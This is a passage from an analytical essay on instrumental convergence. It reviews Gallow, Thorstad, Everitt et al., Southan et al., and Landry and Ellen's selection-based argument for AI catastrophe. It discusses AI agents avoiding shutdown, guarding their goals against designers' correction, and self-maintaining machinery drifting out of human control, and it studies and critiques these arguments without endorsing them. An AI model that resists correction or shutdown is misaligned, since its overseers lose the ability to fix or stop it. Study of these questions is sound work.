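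The argument requires a goal, even though the random procedure, which has none, often stays on too. In the four-outcome case, a random chooser stays on 75% of the time because three of the four outcomes involve staying on, but it isn't using survival as a means to anything. Suppose an engineer rebuilds the machine with ten buttons, only one of which keeps the power on. A procedure that presses a button at random now survives one time in ten, while an agent with any of the 18 orderings still presses the right button, provided it knows which one works. Instrumental convergence, in Bostrom's sense, concerns agents that would choose that button because staying on serves their goals.

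### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks how much we could predict about a superintelligent agent whose desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He thinks it reasonable to doubt that a trained system's desires would be random, or that it would have desires at all, but he grants both for the sake of argument. He then asks whether, when the agent has $n$ acts to choose from, any act has more than a $1/n$ chance of being the rational choice.

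In his model, an agent's desires are about complete histories of the world, which he calls worlds. Each world gets a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The expected number is the same for every world, values above and below it are equally likely, and the number for one world gives no information about the number for any other. A world includes the agent's own choices, so the agent may care about how it reaches a result as well as the result itself. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to use humanity's atoms for something else.

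In a single decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer act $A$ to act $B$ as to prefer $B$ to $A$, so no act has more than a 50% chance of being the best one available. Gallow also proves that with $n$ acts, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

Between those limits, the agent is more likely to choose acts with predictable consequences. Let $P_A(W)$ be the probability that the agent gives to world $W$ if it performs $A$. If the numbers for the worlds come from a normal distribution, the chance that $A$ is the best act rises with

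$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain result, and it falls as the probability spreads over more worlds. The value of an uncertain act is an average over many worlds, so it is less often the best or worst act available. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of the agent choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The figures are similar in an invented case where one act leads to a known world, another to either of two worlds on a coin flip, and the last to any of three worlds with equal probability. The agent chooses these acts 37.5%, 32.4% and 30.1% of the time.

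The effects can be larger when one decision leads to another. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With, say, ten prizes of independent value, it takes the first only if it likes that prize better than the other nine, so it waits 90% of the time. He finds this bias toward acts that allow more choices later both in agents that commit to a plan at the start and in agents that decide again at each step.

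He also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent would certainly choose prize $a$ if its desires changed, but could choose either $a$ or $b$ if they didn't. It compares the one possible future in which its desires change with the better of the two in which they don't. If the values of all three futures come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

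That confirms one item on Bostrom's list, but Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show that having more choices later isn't the same as staying alive. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leaves more plans open than the safe option does, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

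He argues that these biases are too weak to make catastrophe the default outcome. One act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who has to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. It is also unclear whether the biases favor exterminating humanity. A world without people might be easier to predict, but the attempt to remove them would depend on how they responded, which could leave a lot to chance. A world without people might also leave the agent with fewer choices to make, because other agents tend to force decisions on it. And people could help the agent get what it wants as well as threaten it.

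### First moves and whole plans

A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft objected that his models included nothing like gaining technology or resources, so the agent couldn't improve its position for later. Gallow replied that his results covered every decision, including decisions to gain technology or resources. Gaining power early opens up more plans, which makes it more likely that the best plan is among them, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

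The commenter then argued that Gallow was comparing the wrong things. An agent with random desires is as likely to prefer a list of a million small changes to the world as a list that begins with improving the agent's technology and continues with 999,999 larger changes. But nearly all of the best lists could still begin with that improvement, and instrumental convergence is a claim about the first step.

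In a hypothetical example, a traveller has ten days and can either walk up to one kilometre a day, or spend the first day fetching a bicycle and then ride up to ten kilometres a day. The traveller's only goal is to reach one particular place, which is equally likely to be anywhere within 90 kilometres in either direction along a straight road. Walking covers at most ten kilometres in total, so eight ninths of the possible destinations require the bicycle. Yet no complete itinerary is more likely than another to end at the right place.

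In most realistic versions of the example, I expect fetching the bicycle to be more likely than any other opening move. But Gallow assumes that values are independent. If every complete ten-day history had a value unrelated to any other's, travelling further would bring no advantage in itself, and the bicycle would help only by increasing the number of possible histories. If the traveller had the same number of moves to choose from each day with or without it, fetching it would be no more likely than any other opening move.

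Other readers of the draft rejected the assumption because they thought an agent should value similar worlds similarly. That seems right for most goals that people discuss. A paperclip maker, for example, values two histories equally if they contain the same number of paperclips, however much they differ otherwise. But dropping the assumption requires a claim about what agents want, and Gallow argues that the case for catastrophe depends on such claims. One reader also argued that "most goals" is arbitrary unless it refers to the goals that actual training produces.

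### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims and adds a stronger one, that agents are likely to pursue such means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An argument for catastrophe needs this last claim, and he argues that the leading defences don't establish it. He gives the example of money, which would help him with many of his goals. He is glad to receive a salary, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

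Gallow makes a related point about cost. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Some defenders answer that a superintelligence could acquire resources at a much lower cost. He replies that a cost is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already assuming something about its desires. I think this reply overlooks that a more capable agent can often do the same job with less time and energy, which lowers the cost for any agent that would rather not spend them. But greater ability doesn't lower the cost of robbing a bank for someone who objects to robbery.

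Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an agent that cares a little about a region fits this picture. The guarantee that the agent will exploit the region holds only if, by the agent's own scoring, the gain elsewhere outweighs anything that could happen in the region. Someone could accept the theorem and still disagree with them about how much AI systems will care about people. Thorstad defers discussion of their model to a longer version of his paper and concentrates on the theorem about rearranged rewards.

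He points out that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown. An agent trying to disempower humanity would have reason to avoid shutdown, but an agent could also avoid it without trying to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. By "power" they mean the ability to achieve one's goals, which an agent might want in order to save the whales. A defender could answer that resisting shutdown is dangerous anyway, because it removes the simplest way to stop a system with a mistaken goal. That is true, but it falls far short of showing that most agents would try to take over.

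Thorstad also uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely among these states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available outside, so the theorem supports going in. In the four-outcome case, replacing the single shutdown outcome with nine dreams would make twelve outcomes, and the highest reward would fall inside Dreamland in three quarters of the orderings.

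If defenders accept this result, they have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states much the same, they can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states. I think the better answer is to admit this and say which differences between states matter. An agent that wants paperclips, theorems or seedlings gets none of them in Dreamland, however many states there are. This answer restores the tendency to stay on, but only by assuming that most agents have goals about the world outside Dreamland.

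Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a rearranged version of them. Counting rearrangements therefore matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but not necessarily one he could easily have had. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him much more likely to become a criminal.

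Retargetability offers a partial reply, because it can apply to the training process that gives an agent its values. If other rewards would have produced an agent that avoids shutdown, a designer has to choose the rewards carefully. But Turner and Tadepalli count settings without saying how likely anyone is to use each one. Suppose that, 99 times in 100, engineers chose one of the six orderings that favour shutdown, and training worked as they intended. Then 99 in 100 agents would shut down, and the count of 18 to 6 would still be correct.

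Defenders can try to supply the missing probabilities by arguing that training will often produce misaligned goals, meaning goals undesirable from a human point of view. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but notes that even a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else enough to outweigh it. He doubts that capable systems will misunderstand their instructions so badly. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, it rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about an imaginary case may not match what a more capable system would do, and a system can understand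 a moral reason without having a goal that respects it.

The theorems clarify how much direction instrumental convergence requires, though they don't give the probability of a catastrophe. Each agent needs some goal, but different agents can have different goals. The goals must concern results that more time, energy or freedom of action would help bring about. This excludes the agent that wants its milk delivered at once and the one that wants its row of cells left alone, but still allows goals as opposed as 1111 and 0000.

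## Whether convergence survives when the goal itself changes

The proofs of instrumental convergence assume that an agent's goal stays constant while it acts. But learning could alter a real machine's goal, or its owners could rewrite it, and a power supply that it secured for making paperclips might then end up running a greenhouse. Defenders of the thesis answer that a capable agent would try to prevent this, because keeping its final goal is a useful means to almost any goal. If they are right, the assumption of a constant goal will largely hold for capable agents. Otherwise, it matters how much a goal can change before the rest of the thesis fails.

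### Why an agent would guard its goal

Bostrom calls an agent's motive to preserve its final goals goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to work toward its present final goal in the future if it still has that goal, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to it. For example, a paperclip maker that expects its goal to change to gardening also expects fewer paperclips to be made. The argument covers only final goals. Agents often drop instrumental goals as they learn, and the paperclip maker should lose interest in backup batteries once the power grid becomes reliable.

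Bostrom considers an agent's motive to preserve its final goals more fundamental than its motive to survive. A software agent could move to another body or run exact copies of itself, so losing one machine might not set back its goals. He imagines such agents swapping memories and skills so freely that their final goals would distinguish them better than their bodies or personalities.

The argument needs several premises. The goal has to concern the future, because an agent that cares only about the present minute loses nothing if it cares about something else in the next one. The agent's later actions have to make a difference, which they might not if a thousand other machines would make the same paperclips anyway. The agent must see the change coming and be able to prevent it without giving up too much. It must also judge the future by its current goal, not the one it will have then. Most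 of the later dispute is about this last premise, though it may look too obvious to mention.

Bostrom allows that an agent might deliberately change its final goals in four kinds of situation. If others can inspect its goals, it might make keeping its word a final goal so that they trust it enough to make deals. Others may also have preferences about its goals, and it could have reason to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Finally, it could delete part of a goal if storing and processing that part takes more resources than the part is ever likely to be worth.

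In all of these cases, the agent's present goal gives it a reason to change that goal, so the reasoning that usually favors keeping a goal favors changing it instead. Humans are a harder case. Bostrom notes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone deciding to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake later, even though they don't yet. He suggests that such a person might already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or might want the experience of being a parent, which includes coming to value the child for its own sake.

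### Which goal judges the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the argument formally. In one version of their model, the agent takes an action in the world at every step and also picks the utility function it will use at the next step. They compare three ways for an agent to value its plans. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at time $t$, let $x_{1:k}$ be the history of the world up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount rate. What they call a realistic agent maximises

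$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(x_{1:k})\right]$$

and correctly predicts that its later self will act on whatever utility function it then has. A hedonistic agent replaces $u_t$ with $u_{k+1}$, so it scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that point. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own later actions as if modifying itself had no effect on them.

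Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility to 1, the highest possible value, whatever happens on the board. The hedonistic agent uses the command, because no plan can beat a permanent score of 1. The realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would stop trying to win. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might use the command or damage itself by accident.

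Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only harmless modifications, such as changes that speed up its code without affecting what it does. Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only if the change brings a strict gain. The later proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

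Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well in their model, which measures performance by the original utility function. The comparison is still useful because all three agents pursue their goals competently, yet only one has a reason to protect its goal. So goal preservation doesn't follow from intelligence or from having a goal without a further assumption about how the agent evaluates its future. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it applies whether or not the original goal was good. If designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct that function, and it may switch off its own exploration if exploring lowers the utility it expects.

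### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. Suppose an agent takes the means to its goal until Monday night, then drops the goal. They conclude that the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

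This fits an established view of instrumental reason, the wide-scope approach, which Way defends in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. On this view, rationality requires a person either to intend the necessary means or not to intend the end. Someone who plans to run a marathon and knows it takes months of training can comply by training or by giving up the marathon.

The paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational. It doesn't predict that AI systems will do so. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan agrees that keeping a goal is usually rational and normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

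One critic in that discussion adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. If she doesn't press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is passing up something she needs to get one. The paper already addresses this objection, accepting that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later but making an exception when the means is the goal itself, because by the time the wall is left unfinished, painting it is no longer Marian's goal. The critic replies that irrationality lies in failing to take a necessary means, as Marian does on the first day, rather than in failing to achieve the goal.

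The critic has the stronger argument, at least for an agent who cares whether the wall gets painted. It would be irrational for Marian to throw away her only brush on the first day, even though the painting would not stop until the second. Losing the goal has the same effect on the wall as losing the brush. The exception makes sense only if she cares instead about never failing at a goal while she holds it, which she could achieve without painting any walls.

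Southan denies other readers' suspicion that the paper assumes a short-sighted agent, or one that judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. He suggests that an agent could judge the future by its present goal and still treat failures as irrelevant if they happen after it no longer has the goal. His example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday and declines a slice on Tuesday. By his count she has zero failures, the same as if she had kept the goal and eaten the cake.

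That count leaves out successes. If Ronya counts slices eaten in pursuit of her goal, keeping the goal gets her one slice and dropping it gets her none. If she counts only failures, she has a reason to drop any goal she might fail at, since she can't fail at a goal she doesn't have. So neither way of counting makes her indifferent in general to keeping or dropping the goal, although it may be possible to design an agent that is. One commenter in the discussion thought that attempts to formalise such an agent had so far failed.

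Another reader and Southan also disagree about what a goal is. The reader argued that a goal without anything like a desire behind it is hardly a goal, as when an employee tells the boss that finishing a report is a goal but doesn't want to finish it. Southan defines a goal only as an end that an agent intends to bring about. He accepts that people may well build AI systems that protect their goals, but points out that this would be a claim about how those systems work. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would also hold for a superintelligence unlike anything people have built.

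The objection that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational succeeds in part. Everitt and colleagues also had to assume a particular kind of evaluation to derive goal preservation, and Gallow found only a bias toward keeping one's desires, even among agents that plan ahead. But the objection concerns goal preservation, which is just one item on Bostrom's list. An agent that might later drop its goal still has a use for resources such as electricity while it pursues that goal.

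### Change that nobody chooses

Both sides of that dispute treat a change of goal as something the agent decides on. A different argument, from online discussions of AI alignment, concerns changes that come with learning. According to this argument, a highly capable mind needs some source of new knowledge, and gaining that much knowledge would change the mind deeply, including parts its designers thought were its permanent core. Many strong pressures would act on every part, so only the features that something actively maintains would persist. A feature is reflectively stable if a mind that has it would keep it after examining and rebuilding itself.

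If this is right, a goal won't necessarily last just because the agent started with it. The goal would have to influence each round of rebuilding so that the rebuilt agent has it too. The realistic agent does this, but only because it knows what every modification will do, and it could lose that knowledge if it changed deeply. Suppose a machine with the goal of protecting humans learns so much about minds that its old concept of a human no longer matches anything in its picture of the world. It has to carry the goal over into new concepts. There may be several ways to do so that protect different beings, and the machine might choose one without ever noticing that it had made a choice.

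The weakest part of the argument is the step from high capability to deep change. A program that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can learn a great deal without changing those rules. Defenders of the argument reply that a very capable mind would outgrow any core that a programmer could write down, but this is a conjecture about minds that nobody has built. A mind that can rebuild itself also has reasons not to do so constantly, because rebuilding takes effort and can introduce mistakes.

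Even if the argument is right, it affects final goals more than means. An agent that loses interest in both paperclips and electricity will probably need electricity for its next goal too. It can work this out again from scratch, but the usefulness of electricity gives it no reason to go back to paperclips.

### An investment that may outlast the goal

How long a goal has to last depends on how long the means takes to pay off. In an invented example, an agent can pay 10 units to build a power plant, which then produces 1 unit per step for whatever goal the agent has at the time. Before each payment, there is a chance $q$ that an unrelated goal permanently replaces the present one. The present goal survives $k$ steps with probability $(1-q)^k$, so its expected return is

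$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-q)^k = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The return is 19 when $q = 0.05$, so the agent builds the plant, but only 4 when $q = 0.2$, so it doesn't. The return equals the cost when $q = 1/11$, where the goal lasts 11 steps on average.

Suppose the first agent's goal changes from paperclips to theorems before it can build the plant. With the same $q$, the same calculation for theorems gives the same answer. A hundred unrelated goals in a row could each give the agent a reason to build the plant, without the agent ever moving toward any particular final goal. Convergence on building the plant therefore requires goals that persist for a while, but not permanent ones.

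The second agent rejects the plant under every goal it has. This is wasteful over the long run, because the plant would cover its cost in ten steps and then serve every later goal. Tenants who expect to move out soon have the same reason not to insulate their flats. But the second agent would still pay up to 4 for the plant, so agents whose goals change rapidly still converge somewhat on means that are cheap or pay off quickly.

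The site with the eight-hour power cuts gives a similar result. Installing batteries takes two days, after which a machine has power all day instead of two thirds of it. Over $D$ days it gets $D - 2$ full days of power with batteries and $2D/3$ without, so installing them helps a goal that lasts more than six days. A machine that spends ten days each on paperclips, theorems and seedlings would install them at the start, since the paperclips alone would get eight full days of power instead of about 6.7. If its goal changed every five days, the current goal would get three days of power if the machine installed batteries and about 3.3 if it didn't. A machine that considered only its current goal would therefore never install them, even though over the month they would give it 28 days of power instead of 20.

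Impatience further weakens the incentive to invest. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with a very high discount rate might not invest in new technology. In the power plant example, if the agent multiplies the value of a unit by 0.95 for every step of delay, its expected return at $q = 0.05$ falls from 19 to about 9.3, and it no longer builds the plant.

### Goals that overlap and goals that conflict

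An old goal and a new one may have a lot in common. Suppose each new goal keeps a share $s$ of what the previous one valued, so output that serves the new goal still partly serves the old one. The calculation is then the same as before, with $q(1-s)$ in place of $q$. At $q = 0.2$, an overlap of 50% raises the expected return from 4 to 9, which is still slightly too little to justify the investment. An overlap of 60% raises it to 11.5, which is enough. So an agent whose goals change often can still make long-term investments if each change is modest.

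Even a small overlap is enough if it lasts. Suppose a tenth of the plant's output is always useful for the current goal, however many times the goal changes. At $q = 0.2$, the plant takes 65 steps to make up for what went into building it.

Conflicting goals have the opposite effect. In the Bit Universe, an agent that wants its row of cells to read 1111 would be worse off if it left a store of energy to a successor that wanted 0000. If the first change of goal permanently sets the agent against its original goal, each later unit from the plant counts as a loss of 1. At $q = 0.05$, the expected total then peaks at about 5.5 after thirteen steps and falls without limit. The agent does not build a plant that it would have built if its later goals had merely been unrelated. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which a superintelligence that has no rivals but is unsure of its own stability avoids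 technologies that would make its collapse more destructive.

An overlap can also be nearly complete by the agent's standards and still leave out something people care about. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing would never get it more paperclips in any situation it might face, it can drop the second half of the goal without changing what it does. Storing a goal also takes resources, as Bostrom notes, so a rule the agent expects never to need is among the parts of its goal that it would lose least by deleting. If the agent has misjudged which situations it will face, it may no longer have the rule when the rule is needed.

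### An agent that expects to change

The agent decides using its own estimate of $q$, which may be wrong. An agent that believes its goal is permanent will build the plant even if the goal is about to change. The plant then serves its next goal, and if the agent is just as sure that this goal is permanent, it will build the next useful thing too. Short-lived goals can therefore still lead to long-term investments if the agent doesn't know they are short-lived. Researchers have measured goal drift in language models, but what a system would invest in depends on how much drift it expects.

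An agent that correctly expects its goal to change could try to prevent it. At $q = 0.2$ the agent doesn't build the plant, so it gains nothing from it. If it could lower $q$ to 0.05, the plant would return 19 for the 10 needed to build it, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 9 for the protection, and more if its own future work also matters to the goal. The goal-preservation argument therefore gives protection a limited value, which the agent has to weigh against everything else it could do. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model would accept protection on any terms below that limit. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, an agent could refuse without being irrational. That disagreement doesn't affect the earlier calculations, because once the goal has gone, the plant's output serves something else.

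An agent that can't prevent its goal from changing has a reason to put its resources into something useful only for its present goal. A paperclip maker could build a sealed machine that only makes paperclips, and a theorem prover could build one that only proves theorems. These machines would go on serving the old goals after the change, unless the agents took them apart to serve their new ones. If the agents had expected their goals to last, both might have built the same power plant. So expecting change can make agents with different goals choose different means when they would otherwise have chosen the same ones.

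Spreading out the cost can restore the agreement. If the agent could rent the plant for half a unit per step and cancel at any time, it would gain half a unit at every step under any goal that could use the power, no matter how soon the goal changed again.

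## Selection that has a direction but no aim

An agent may build a power plant because doing so serves its goal, but the thousand gardening machines came to stay near their chargers only because their owner scrapped those that ran flat and copied the rest. Landry and Ellen base their case for convergence on this kind of selection, which they argue would push self-maintaining machinery toward conditions in which people can't live, whatever goals the machinery started with. Population genetics supplies the mathematics for part of that argument.

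### How undirected variation becomes directed change

In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had turned to genetics, published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. Let $z_i$ be a number that measures some trait of member $i$, such as height. Let $w_i$ be the number of copies that member $i$ contributes to the next generation, where a member that merely survives counts as one copy of itself. Copies may differ from the original, by $\Delta z_i$ on average. The new average $\bar z'$ is the average over all the copies:

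$$\bar z' = \frac{\operatorname{E}\left[w_i\,(z_i + \Delta z_i)\right]}{\bar w}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\bar w$, the average number of copies, and subtracting $\bar w \bar z$ gives the Price equation:

$$\bar w\,\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \operatorname{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

The left side is the change in the average trait multiplied by the average number of copies. The covariance term represents selection, and it is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if the trait and the number of copies have no linear association. The last term covers any change in the trait between an original and its copies, weighted by how many copies the original leaves.

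Three hypothetical robot gardeners illustrate the equation. Their settings let them go 10, 20 and 30 metres from the charger, an average of 20. The 10-metre machine never runs flat, so the owner keeps it and copies its settings to a new machine. The 20-metre machine survives but isn't copied, and the 30-metre machine runs flat and is scrapped. This leaves 2, 1 and 0 machines with the respective settings. The covariance between distance and number of copies is about −6.7, so the average distance falls to 13.3 metres.

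Now suppose that copying errors are equally likely to make each new setting two metres too long or two metres too short. On average, the last term is then zero and the average setting still falls by 6.7 metres, entirely because of the covariance. The population can therefore move steadily in one direction even though the variation in individual machines favours none, and no term in the equation represents a goal or an end state.

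The last term can also outweigh selection and move the average the other way. If a technician adds 10 metres to every setting after each round, the average rises to 23.3 metres, even though the machines that stay close to the charger still leave the most copies.

Price's equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for plants chosen by a gardener, for bacteria and for folk songs. For the same reason, it can't be used to predict which traits will go with having more copies, or whether those traits will still do so in the next round. The covariance between a trait and the number of copies may also be due to luck, especially in a population as small as three. It is zero if all the members are identical, however hard the environment is, because there are no differences to select.

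### Two per cent a generation

A small advantage can matter a great deal if it lasts. Suppose two variants of a program start with 500 copies each. One grows by 2% a generation and the other doesn't grow. After 200 generations the growing variant has multiplied by $1.02^{200}$, or about 52, and makes up 98% of the population. If the growing variant had started as one copy in a million, it would take about 700 generations to reach half the population.

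The other variant still has its 500 copies. Its share has shrunk only because the growing variant now has so many more. It loses copies only if the two compete for something limited. If the computers had room for just 1,000 programs in total, about 19 of the original 500 would remain.

Suppose inspectors also remove some of the growing variant in every generation.

| Share of the growing variant removed each generation | Its growth after removal | Its share of the population after 200 generations |
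|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 98% |
| 1% | about 1% | 88% |
| 2% | just below zero | 48% |
| 3% | −1% | 11% |

Removing 1% only delays the outcome, but removing 3% reverses it, so the inspectors don't need to find every copy. New cases don't have to accumulate either. Suppose one ordinary copy in 10,000 turns into the growing variant by mistake in each generation. If the inspectors remove 3% of that variant, it settles at just under 1% of the population. Geneticists use the same calculation for harmful mutations, which keep arising but stay rare because selection keeps removing them.

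Given these calculations, the main question in the dispute over Landry and Ellen's argument is whether anything could keep removing the dangerous variants faster than they grow.

### The premises of substrate-needs convergence

Will Petillo, who worked with Ellen on the text, summarises the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a later series of essays, limits the theory to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. It wouldn't apply to a chatbot that depends on a company's engineers for electricity and spare parts, except as a step towards such an ecosystem.

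The argument begins with the fact that every physical part eventually fails, so a system that lasts has to make replacements. For computer hardware, that means running mines, chemical plants and chip factories. This is hard to dispute, but selection also requires inheritance, meaning that a successful part's replacements resemble it more than they resemble other parts. When someone replaces a pump using a standard drawing, the new pump inherits nothing from the old one, however well the old one worked. Software does pass on its features when it is copied, and so does a hardware design that is built again because the last batch lasted longer.

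Variants then arise. Petillo includes not only stray changes to single bits but also new code the system learns from what it encounters, new ways of assembling hardware and new connections between old components. A component that does one job may turn out to do another in its new surroundings. Any system that learns will produce variation of this kind. It doesn't follow that some of this variation will make components grow or spread more than the system intended, but that is plausible for a system with billions of parts.

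Some variants have effects that help them persist. Imagine a controller that happens to keep its server room two degrees colder than the others. Its machines fail less often, so the maintenance software copies its settings to other rooms. After many rounds of copying, all the rooms are colder and the system draws more river water to cool them. Nobody set out to use more river water, and no controller represents the river.

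Landry presents this step as survivorship in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*. The first cells didn't want to reproduce, but those that couldn't are no longer here. Landry accepted an illustration from the host, Jim Rutt. If there are 10,000 early general AI systems in 2050 and only a few tend to expand and improve themselves, those few and their descendants will dominate by 2100. This requires neither consciousness nor great intelligence, and Landry thinks machines a tenth as intelligent as people would be enough.

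That conclusion depends on what makes a system leave more copies. At present, companies decide which AI models to run on more machines and which to retire, so being useful to customers is a large part of what selection favours. Landry expects this to change gradually as people hand over one job after another because it's cheaper or more comfortable, until the machines can do without them. He gives the example of chip factories, which already keep people out of their cleanest rooms because dust and moisture ruin the chips. People who insisted on staying in charge would slow this change, but he expects gaps in their oversight, each of which would let the machinery become slightly better at persisting.

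The system could try to correct these effects itself. Ellen divides this into detecting what is going on, modelling it, simulating what will follow, comparing the result with what the system values, and acting to correct it. Sensors miss things, models simplify, and corrections arrive late, so control covers only some of the effects. This is a modest claim, but Petillo's fifth step is much stronger. It holds that a superintelligent system would always need more control to preserve its goals than is available to any system of any type.

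Finally, the argument requires that selection favour conditions in which people can't live. Making silicon for chips takes temperatures above 1,400 degrees Celsius, while computation runs best in the cold. Human bodies need something close to room temperature throughout their lives. Landry also says that the prospects for alignment between two kinds of agent depend on how much of their metabolism they share.

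Chips and people can share a planet even though their needs differ. A furnace has to be hot inside, and people have lived near furnaces for thousands of years. Ellen herself points out that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures than people do, which implies that the ranges overlap. The argument therefore works only if selection keeps pushing the whole environment toward whatever suits machines best, long after conditions are good enough for them.

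Petillo answers that human industry is subject to a restraint that machines would lack. People who ruin their surroundings suffer for it, and some have learned from local collapses to hold back. A self-sufficient machine could lose the forests and the fish without losing anything it needs. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks machines would leave some part of the living world alone, since selection acts on every part of the system all the time. The difference between people and machines is real, but selection can act everywhere without favouring expansion everywhere. A component that spreads into a swamp, for example, may use more resources keeping itself dry than it gains.

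### Needs without motives

Readers often restate the theory as a claim about what machines will want. In an online exchange with Ellen, one critic said that under the theory, AI systems would have an incentive to come and despoil the Earth. Ellen rejected both "incentive" and "motive", and said he had chosen the word "needs" deliberately.

He used the example of feathers. Some small dinosaurs had hair-like projections on their front legs, which became more like feathers and were then used for gliding and later for flight. No dinosaur had an incentive to turn its hairs into feathers, and none was planning to fly. Supposing otherwise treats evolution as heading for goals that could have been listed in advance. Ellen objected for the same reason when the critic wrote that the descendants of friendly machines might destroy the biosphere "in order to" make new parts. He thought the paraphrase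 was good overall, but that those three words implied intention.

If the theory is right, a designer who inspected the machine's goals would find nothing wrong with them, because the pressure comes from which components last, not from what the machine is trying to do. Rewarding the machine for protecting people wouldn't remove the pressure.

The word "needs" can also mislead. A chip needs clean power in the sense that it fails without it, but it doesn't follow that a population of chips will come to be surrounded by more clean power. That happens only if some variants cause it, if the benefit goes to them or their copies more than to their rivals, and if nothing removes them first. A variant that uses its own resources to cool the whole planet helps every computer equally, including those that do nothing, so selection among components puts it at a disadvantage. Biologists have long had to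 explain how traits can spread when they benefit a group but harm the individuals that carry them, and the answers depend on details such as whether the benefits fall mostly on relatives. The theory needs a similar explanation for the planet-wide effects it predicts. Direct side effects, such as waste heat from components that are each multiplying for their own benefit, are easier to explain.

### Whether a system could notice and resist

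An aligned superintelligence could presumably understand this argument as well as the people who made it. One of Ellen's critics concluded that such a system would see the danger and make sure its own decisions, rather than selection, determined what happened to the Earth. Others suggested it could stop modifying itself, or help humanity for twenty years and then shut down.

Defenders of the theory have replied that this may come too late. If the system has already spread around the world and some of its parts have begun to drift, the parts that are hardest to shut down would keep running after a shutdown order. A system still inside a laboratory could stop more easily, but a competitor might then build one that doesn't hold itself back. That reply is strong, but it concerns what companies and governments would do and gives no reason to think that an aligned system couldn't control itself.

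Ellen argues by comparing control with selection. Control works through feedback from sensors to actuators, so it reaches only the effects that the system can measure and influence. Selection also works through feedback, but it can act through any physical effect that helps a component persist. Because the effects open to selection greatly outnumber those under control, Ellen concludes that control must eventually fail. He adds that more intelligence makes the problem worse, because it requires more components, and the possible interactions among components grow much faster than their number.

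The outcome depends on how strongly each side changes the number of copies, but the comparison counts effects instead. In the example with the inspectors, removing 3% of the growing variant was enough to outweigh its 2% advantage, whether that advantage came from one effect or a million. The inspectors could remove any component that used more than its allotted power, without needing to trace the causes.

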